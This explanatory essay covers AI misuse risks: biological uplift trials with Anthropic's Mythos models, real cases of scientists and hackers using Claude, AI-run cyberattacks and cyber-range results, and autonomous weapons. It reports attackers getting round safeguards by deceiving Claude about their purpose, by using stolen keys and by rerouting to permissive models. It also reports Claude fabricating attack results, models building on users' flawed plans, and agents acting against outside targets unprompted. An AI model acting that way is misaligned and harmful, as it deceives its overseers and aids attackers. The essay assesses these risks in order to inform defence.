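In a second trial, ten biologists were asked to plan a catastrophe using Mythos Preview. Graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on users' unworkable ideas instead of objecting to them. But specialists in the field could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios with it. The experts who rated its help typically gave it 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time, and none gave it a 4.

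Later cards describe a gradual improvement. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI for a defensive exercise on a crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The card also reports that the model presented guesses as established figures and made errors of scale. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

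The card for Mythos 5.2, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a similar team exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was not yet over Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would put it over. He also doubted that this method would warn of a sudden jump. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, also accepted Anthropic's judgement but criticised its dependence on a few experts and the lack of independent checks.

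Anthropic has changed the threshold. In April it covered any model able to "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already qualified, because they make researchers more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the wording. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below the threshold. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The revised threshold, recorded in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, covers only models that can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

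The new definition is more precise and harder to meet. Every model so far has stayed below the threshold, but readers who notice only that could miss how much more models now help trained people.

Anthropic's lower threshold, for known weapons, covers help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether its models cross this threshold and treats them as if they do. In April it judged the catastrophic risk in this category, with its safeguards in place, to be "very low but not negligible". By September it had changed this to "low, but still not negligible".

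### Novices or trained biologists

Developers have designed their biological safeguards mainly to stop novices. There are far more novices than virologists, so even if malice is equally rare in both groups, most malicious people will be novices. A novice also has more to learn from a model. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least about, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

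Others think that trained biologists deserve more attention because they can recognise bad advice, have practical skills that a model can't provide, and in many cases have a laboratory. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had no AI model to help him. If models become dangerous gradually, they will probably give a capable biologist enough help to make a weapon well before they give a beginner enough, and trials with undergraduates would then reveal the danger late.

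Relative uplift is a poor guide to whether a model adds more risk through novices or through trained biologists. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, a fourfold increase. It raises a trained biologist's chance from 10 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000, an increase of a fifth. But the biologist's chance rises by 2 in 1,000, about 67 times the novice's rise of 3 in 100,000. The model would add more risk through novices only if more than about 67 of them made an attempt for every biologist who did.

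Nobody knows that ratio, but the published results suggest that in 2026 the absolute gain was larger for trained people, who start much closer to success and waste less of the help. Beginners could catch up if models got better at correcting users' mistakes without being asked, which testers find they still do poorly.

### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides rare evidence about real users. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of these people appear to have been working scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions, organisms and methods most likely to identify them or help someone else do the same.

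In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and escape immune defences. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, although it looked like civilian research. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's operator regained access within days of being banned and sent sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model.

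In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher could use only two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that their help was limited and mostly clerical.

In the third case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The application concerned how certain viruses evade the immune system, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two cases involved using computers to design toxins, in state-supported programmes whose stated goals were largely medical. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

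Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the conversations could not have shown whether any did. Experiments that show how a virus evades immunity can help someone make a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. A scientist may also not know what a programme is for, as most of those in the Soviet programme did not.

The users' secrecy is ambiguous too. Anthropic treats disguised accounts and hidden locations as warning signs, but a cancer researcher in one of these countries would also have had to hide their location to use Claude. The instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague is harder to explain innocently, though a researcher might do that to protect unpublished work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check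 its reading of the five cases because it left out the details they would need.

The third, fourth and fifth cases are the hardest to reconcile with the argument about jailbreaks, because nobody in them had to defeat the biological filter. Anthropic had built the filter to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, so it let this work through largely as designed. A stricter filter would also have stopped people developing painkillers and vaccines. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos.

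### Materials, DNA orders and detection

Even a person with a correct plan and the skill to follow it needs materials and somewhere to work. The trials provide almost no evidence about this stage, because Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory and the biologists in Anthropic's trial only had to submit documents. A model might also help with practical arrangements, and Anthropic's expert testers rated Mythos 5.1 as very strong on logistics. But no published trial has measured how much difference that help makes, and researchers could not ethically run the most realistic version of such a trial.

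Governments can strengthen DNA-synthesis screening, which is one obstacle to making a biological weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders. Anthropic has used a SecureBio test of whether a model can design orders that would pass these checks and still yield a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten target organisms, while Anthropic's lower threshold for concern was all ten. This result is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic increasingly doubts that a high score would mean the designs worked biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

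Screening also protects only where suppliers do it. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician and journalist Céline Gounder responded to the five cases by pointing to gaps in US rules on DNA screening and risky research. She wrote that there were no legal guardrails against such uses of AI and that Anthropic had acted voluntarily. Unlike improving one model's safeguards, closing the gaps in screening would work regardless of which model an attacker had used, including an open-weight model that nobody monitors. It would do less against a scientist whose laboratory already holds dangerous material.

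Detection is also more likely to catch beginners. A novice may attract attention by placing unfamiliar orders and having to explain purchases that don't fit their job, while a professional's questions and orders look like everyone else's in the field. Developers can make hosted models less useful for making weapons even when they can't tell who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, its filters pass flagged biology questions to a less capable model, which also gives some legitimate researchers worse answers.

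Because these obstacles remain, the risk of an attack should rise by less than the uplift measured in a laboratory trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. No one has measured this relationship, and the forecasters had greatly overestimated how many of Active Site's participants would succeed. A doubling would still be a serious increase in a danger that could kill millions, even if most attempts continued to fail.

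## Whether jailbroken models could make cyberattacks catastrophic

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model can carry it out as well as plan it. A biological attack still requires someone with the skill to do the laboratory work, even if a model writes the plan. The early steps of the argument are therefore easier to establish for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. It is much less clear that even many cyberattacks could do harm on the scale of a pandemic.

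### Advising, automating and operating

A model that only gives advice saves an attacker some time, but the attacker still needs the skill to use the answers. A model can also automate parts of an operation, such as writing malicious software or sorting stolen files, but someone skilled must still connect the parts and decide what to do when one fails. When an agent runs most of an operation, the human only picks targets, approves important steps and checks results.

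An attacker can carry out far more attacks when a model does most of the work. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work. If a model's advice saves 10 of those hours, a person can carry out about 1.1 times as many attacks. If an agent does 90 of those hours, the same person can supervise ten attacks in the time one used to take. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work, each person can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many attacks, which is 5 times as many at 80% and 100 times as many at 99%. This assumes that the AI's mistakes don't create extra work for the supervisor.

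Supervising an agent also takes less skill than breaking into a network, so an agent can enable people to attack companies they could never have attacked on their own, as well as make experienced attackers more productive.

### Attacks that people have run with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In September 2025 the company detected a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of these organisations.

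Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, so the attackers had to check everything.

The operators got Claude's help by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. This is a borderline case between jailbreaking a model and hiding the purpose of a request from it. Anthropic certainly meant Claude to refuse to attack real organisations, but it also wants Claude to help people who defend them.

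By September 2026, criminals, activists and other spies were working in much the same way. The table gives Anthropic's figures for some of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Who ran it | Targets | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations | Much of the work, with a person making each targeting decision | Took email records from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a government body |
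| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for software flaws around the clock and ran many agents in parallel | Took student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency |
| Criminals who stole data for extortion | Several companies | Nearly all the work in one theft | Took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider |
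| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations | Ran teams of agents with little supervision | Entered at least 14 organisations |

Anthropic does not describe any attacker in these cases misrepresenting their purpose. Several relied instead on stolen access, including the activist, who worked for a month entirely on access keys taken from Anthropic's customers. A stolen key gets around identity checks and account bans because the account belongs to someone innocent, but the model's training and filters still apply. Those safeguards evidently allowed a good deal of malicious use on the models involved. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable and better-protected Fable and Mythos models. That may mean the safeguards worked, or that attackers preferred easier models or avoided detection.

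None of these operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, though two of the groups used Claude to find software flaws that were not publicly known. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. So far, autonomy seems to have increased the number of attacks one person can run more than the damage each attack does.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users were still preparing attacks with Claude rather than running them with it. About two-thirds had used it to develop malicious software, while only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

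Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether an attack succeeded, and the sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

Their finding about skill is more useful for judging who can attack. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. In the past, a wide range of techniques suggested an experienced team, but now it may only show that someone has a capable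 model.

### What the strongest models can do in tests

AISI, the UK institute whose jailbreak tests were described earlier, also measures what models can do without safeguards. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level cybersecurity exercises. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

Such exercises test separate skills, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to combine many steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a shorter attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs physical machinery. AISI described the ranges as small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered.

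AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no route that the designers deliberately left open. Both Astra models took control of the range without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

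Zorz lists several ways the test differed from a real attack. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion. AISI had to switch off one standard security feature for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but real users and neglected systems would often help an attacker. AISI also thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

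When the safeguards are on, an attacker would first have to get past them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks also holds over long tasks.

The absence of active defenders is probably the most important gap in the evidence on catastrophe, because an attack on many organisations has to stay hidden or move faster than people can respond. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives some evidence about staying hidden. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores rose more on simulated network attacks, from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%.

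Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's classification seems more alarming. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that, without step-by-step human direction, can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, when Astra came out, it was the company's first model to reach the threshold. Testers mean different levels of protection by "hardened", which may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

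Open-weight models have also improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open-weight model from November performs about as well as a closed one from June on three new ranges. Neither could complete AISI's hardest range. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that matches GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between about March and June 2027, and attackers will be able to run it without a jailbreak.

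### Whether attack or defence gains more

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so more capable AI doesn't automatically mean more successful attacks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expects attackers to gain more, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's computers, but a hospital whose agent crashed its own could harm patients.

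Attackers also need only one way in, and they can try thousands of organisations at once. Defenders have to install each fix on every affected machine, often after testing that it won't break anything. The faster an attack moves, the more this delay matters. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That much time could easily pass before anyone read an alert.

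Defenders have a large advantage because a software maker can fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the update. AI has made fixing flaws much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux's core software fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Developers can also use models to search new code for flaws before they release it, when attackers have had no chance to exploit them.

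Formal verification could give defenders more lasting protection. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program can never fail in a specified way. The work has traditionally been very slow. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. If AI models can write the proofs, verification could become practical for much more software.

A proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. Proving that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, removes a class of flaws but does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Much of the software in use is also too old to rewrite or verify soon.

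The statistics so far partly support both sides. Martin reported in September and again in early November that experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency linked the lower cost of attacks to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

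These findings are compatible, because software makers may be fixing new flaws fast enough to stop most attackers from using them, while AI helps attackers find organisations that never dealt with the old ones. Part of the November rise may also come from existing attackers who switched to AI, in which case total attacks would have grown by less.

The balance between attack and defence therefore probably depends on the target. Large technology companies can use the best models to find and fix their own flaws, but organisations with few security staff and old equipment face more attacks with roughly the same defences. Many power, water and health systems are in this second group because they keep their machinery for decades and can't easily shut down for updates. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

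### From many attacks to a catastrophe

The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, ten times the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law. Society recovered, as it has from every cyberattack so far.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, thinks cyberattacks alone are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Its *Catastrophic AI misuse* argues that even the most damaging attacks on society would not come close to causing extinction. The nonprofit takes cyberattacks seriously mainly because they could give someone access to more dangerous technology, such as autonomous weapons, nuclear arsenals, or information for making a biological weapon.

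Some of the 2026 cases show attackers already looking for such access. The group linked to Russia stole a complete set of development software for a drone's vision system. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt failed. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely, so one successful theft could add to the biological danger long after the company had repaired its network. The intruder might also be an AI agent, since agents tested for AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acted against outside targets without being told to.

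A cyberattack might also become a catastrophe by causing a long failure of infrastructure. Water pumps, refrigerators, hospitals, fuel stations, telephones and payment systems all need electricity. Backup supplies last for days or perhaps weeks, after which people would start to die from unsafe water and lack of food or medical care. If the failure covered a continent for months, millions of people could plausibly die.

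Past failures have been much shorter. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled around 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and most organisations recovered within days. But in both cases the people doing the repairs had working telephones, fuel and suppliers. Repairs would have been much harder if neighbouring regions had failed too, or if attackers had kept striking during them. Large transformers can also take more than a year to replace if an attack physically damages them.

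Past cyberattacks are a poor guide to the worst that a well-resourced group could do with AI. Without agents, attacking many power grids at once would require many experts, because grids use different equipment and each takes time to study. Agents could do much of that work, just as they let one activist pursue 42 organisations. 80,000 Hours may therefore be too confident about the upper limit on the damage.

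The attack would still have to succeed almost everywhere. If an attacker had a 90% chance of disabling each of 20 power grids, and the chances were independent, they would disable all 20 only about 12% of the time. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because a flaw in widely used equipment could affect many grids at once. But each grid would also have to stay down while engineers disconnected it from the internet, ran what they could by hand and warned everyone else.

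Few people would want a cyberattack to be catastrophic. Criminals need victims who can pay, and the governments with the strongest hackers depend on the world economy. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. War is an exception, since each side might want the other's power grid to fail. An attack can also spread further than planned, as NotPetya did when it moved from Ukraine to companies around the world.

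Even a power failure lasting many months would leave survivors with farmland, tools, books and people who know how to rebuild a grid. Regions that already live with unreliable electricity would lose less and could help others. Such a failure could cause a global catastrophe, but a permanent collapse would almost certainly need some further cause. In that case the blackout would be a risk factor, for instance by leaving hospitals and vaccine factories without power during a pandemic.

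## What autonomous weapons are and how they spread

Armed forces order autonomous weapons openly, without having to defeat a safeguard, and have used simple kinds for decades. People disagree about how common these weapons are largely because they disagree about what it means for a weapon to select its own target.

### Two definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how the US military develops and uses autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon should attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific group, but "any tank of this model" cannot.

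The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses instead on what triggers the attack. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. As a result, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

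Neither definition requires AI, and the two classify most weapons the same way. They differ on land mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the Pentagon leaves out of its directive. They may also differ on some homing missiles. The Pentagon treats a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the attacker's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when fired at a lone warship and autonomous when fired into a crowded strait. The ICRC exempts weapons that lock on to a target someone has already defined, but makes no similar exception based on the attacker's tactics.

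| System | Who or what picks the target | Pentagon | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that homes in on a target its pilot marked | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area for a type of target | The drone | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Defensive gun in automatic mode | The gun, while a person can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
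| Land mine | Whoever or whatever sets it off | Outside the directive | Autonomous |
| Decision-support system | A person, from the software's proposals | Not a weapon | Not autonomous |

The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Careful decisions about where and when to activate a weapon can satisfy this standard. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders often cite a stricter US rule that does not exist. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

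### Lost radio links and defensive guns

Suppose a pilot is steering a drone towards a tank when enemy jamming cuts the radio link. If the pilot has already marked the tank and the drone only completes the attack, neither definition counts the drone as autonomous, because a human chose the target. But if the drone loses the tank and looks for another, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon hasn't made clear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

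A directive that the U.S. Department of Defense cancelled in 2023 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that they would not pick new targets if communications failed. The current directive has no such explicit rule, but a weapon designed to pick new targets would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior officials' approval.

Real cases are difficult to classify from outside, because a drone's wreckage may show what it could do but not whether a person picked the target. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike air bases deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens, but that the drones could also continue without a signal and identify and prioritise targets. In Libya, UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government had used the Turkish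 Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this.

Defensive guns are easier to classify and worry people less. A gun that protects a ship from missiles may have only seconds to fire, so its crew can let it choose targets, intervening if something goes wrong. It is autonomous under both definitions, but the Pentagon exempts it from senior review if it fires only at objects, such as missiles. The ICRC notes that armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons against military objects, mostly away from civilians and nearly always under supervision, though mines are the major exception.

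Supervision can still fail when people have little time to question the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three people.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, and a human formally decides. The best-known is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir supplies the current system, which helps officers combine many kinds of intelligence and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

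That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without thinking. Twenty-one officers working in parallel around the clock could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, and planners may have chosen many of them before the war. How carefully people checked the targets depends on the number of reviewers, the time they had and whether they could see the evidence behind each proposal.

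One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause has not been established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

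Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

Both companies have an interest in how the public sees their products, and their statements do not establish the cause. An analyst working from old information could have made the same mistake without any software, but software could make such a mistake more likely by presenting old information as current or by proposing targets faster than people can check them.

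A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered Maven, because a person formally makes the decision. Promises by AI companies have the same gap, since a company can keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons and still help an army choose targets. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in February 2026 over using Claude in such weapons. Just Security warns that rules written for individual weapons may work poorly as autonomy moves into the networks that connect them.

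### Why they spread more easily than nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either usually takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and spies can look for, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. No component of an autonomous drone is as scarce. Its motors, batteries, cameras and chips are much the same as those in consumer drones, and a small attack drone of the type common in Ukraine costs a few hundred dollars.

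The software is even harder to control because copying it costs almost nothing. *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* (404 Media, 2025) reports that the Spiderweb drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that began as a hobbyist project. Military software can also be stolen, as when the hackers linked to Russia took a drone's vision software. AI models can also help people write such software. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic found developers based in Russia had used Claude to build software for a coordinated swarm of kamikaze drones. The developers had loaded it onto real hardware for simulations before Anthropic banned their accounts.

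Jamming gives armies an immediate reason to add autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. A person can still choose the target, but a drone that can follow a tank on camera already has much of the technology needed to search for one.

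Armies can keep human control of drones despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also use drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Each of these drones still needs a pilot, so an army that is short of pilots will still want autonomy.

Exports spread complete weapons to countries that could not have designed them. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters by itself, and Israel exported it to several buyers, including China. The Kargu-2 reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo.

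### How widely armies and other groups use them

The war in Ukraine has made drones common, but far fewer choose their own targets. Ukrainian officials said the country built about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of which needed a pilot. Lee cites Reuters reporting from November 2025 that both armies had used AI-assisted drones that lock on to targets. That ability alone makes a drone at most semi-autonomous.

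A clearer case is Russia's V2U drone, which Just Security dates to February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but it can examine the drones that land on its territory.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (November 2026) reported that, according to activists, drones that can strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widely used. This is believable because people campaigning for a ban would have little reason to understate the problem.

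Non-state groups have adopted drones quickly. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from modified commercial drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, Yemen's Houthi movement has sent long-range drones against ships and Israel, and Mexican drug cartels have used drones to drop explosives. In the well-documented cases, a person flew the drone or set its destination. But the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also covers home-made mines that explode when someone steps on them, so under that definition insurgents have used autonomous weapons for decades.

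A group that can already arm a commercial drone would mainly need suitable software and a small onboard computer to make it autonomous. A competent group could probably get a few such weapons now, but getting thousands, with explosives and people to prepare them, is much harder to do in secret.

### Whether cheap drones could be weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch any number of them. A million remotely piloted attacks would take 10,000 pilots ten days if each pilot flew ten drones a day. Autonomous drones would need no pilots, so money and transport would limit the size of an attack instead.

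A million drones at $500 each would cost $500 million. If one in five killed someone, the attack would kill 200,000 people, close to the higher estimates for the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones would leave buildings standing, and the attacker could try to pick out people by age, sex or uniform. The attacker could also start with a small attack and expand it, whereas even the smallest use of nuclear weapons would be an obvious escalation.

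Mass killings have usually needed many willing participants. In Rwanda in 1994, probably hundreds of thousands of people took part in murdering at least half a million others with machetes and guns in about 100 days. Soldiers and neighbours can refuse to take part, warn the victims or testify later. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to obey it, which may matter more than the weapons' lower cost.

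In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, rejected the scenario shown in a short film that Russell helped make. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, that defences would fail, or that terrorists could obtain such weapons and coordinate a large attack. Russell and three co-authors disagreed in a reply the next month and called for a treaty to prevent mass production.

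The limits on drones' range support Scharre's argument. Small battery-powered drones typically fly for less than an hour, so the attacker has to bring them close to the victims. Drones that can fly hundreds of kilometres generally cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, a million would cost $30 billion.

The logistics would also be difficult. If each drone weighed two kilograms with its explosive, a million would weigh 2,000 tonnes, and people would have to charge, arm and position them all without anyone noticing. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Spiderweb used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. But Ukraine had to smuggle those drones across an enemy country. A government attacking its own citizens, or a city near its border, would face far fewer obstacles.

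Countermeasures against drones include nets, guns, interceptor drones, walls and closed doors. Jamming the radio link to a pilot doesn't stop a drone that flies without one, but some of these drones rely on satellite navigation, which defenders can also disrupt. A surprise attack on an unprepared city would probably kill many more people than later attacks, because survivors would stay indoors and armies would bring in defences. Defenders are at a financial disadvantage when they use missiles worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to shoot down $500 drones, but cheap guns and interceptors reduce this disadvantage.

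These objections make terrorists very unlikely to carry out an attack on this scale, but they apply less to a large state. At one death for every five drones, killing three million people would take 15 million drones, about seven times Ukraine's reported production in 2024. A major industrial power could plausibly build that many. It could also kill millions with weapons it already has, so the added danger comes mainly from governments that lack nuclear weapons or enough people willing to do the killing. Killing a tenth of humanity would take about four billion drones, far beyond current production.

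### The Geneva talks and the Pentagon's plans

For 13 years, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 members. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

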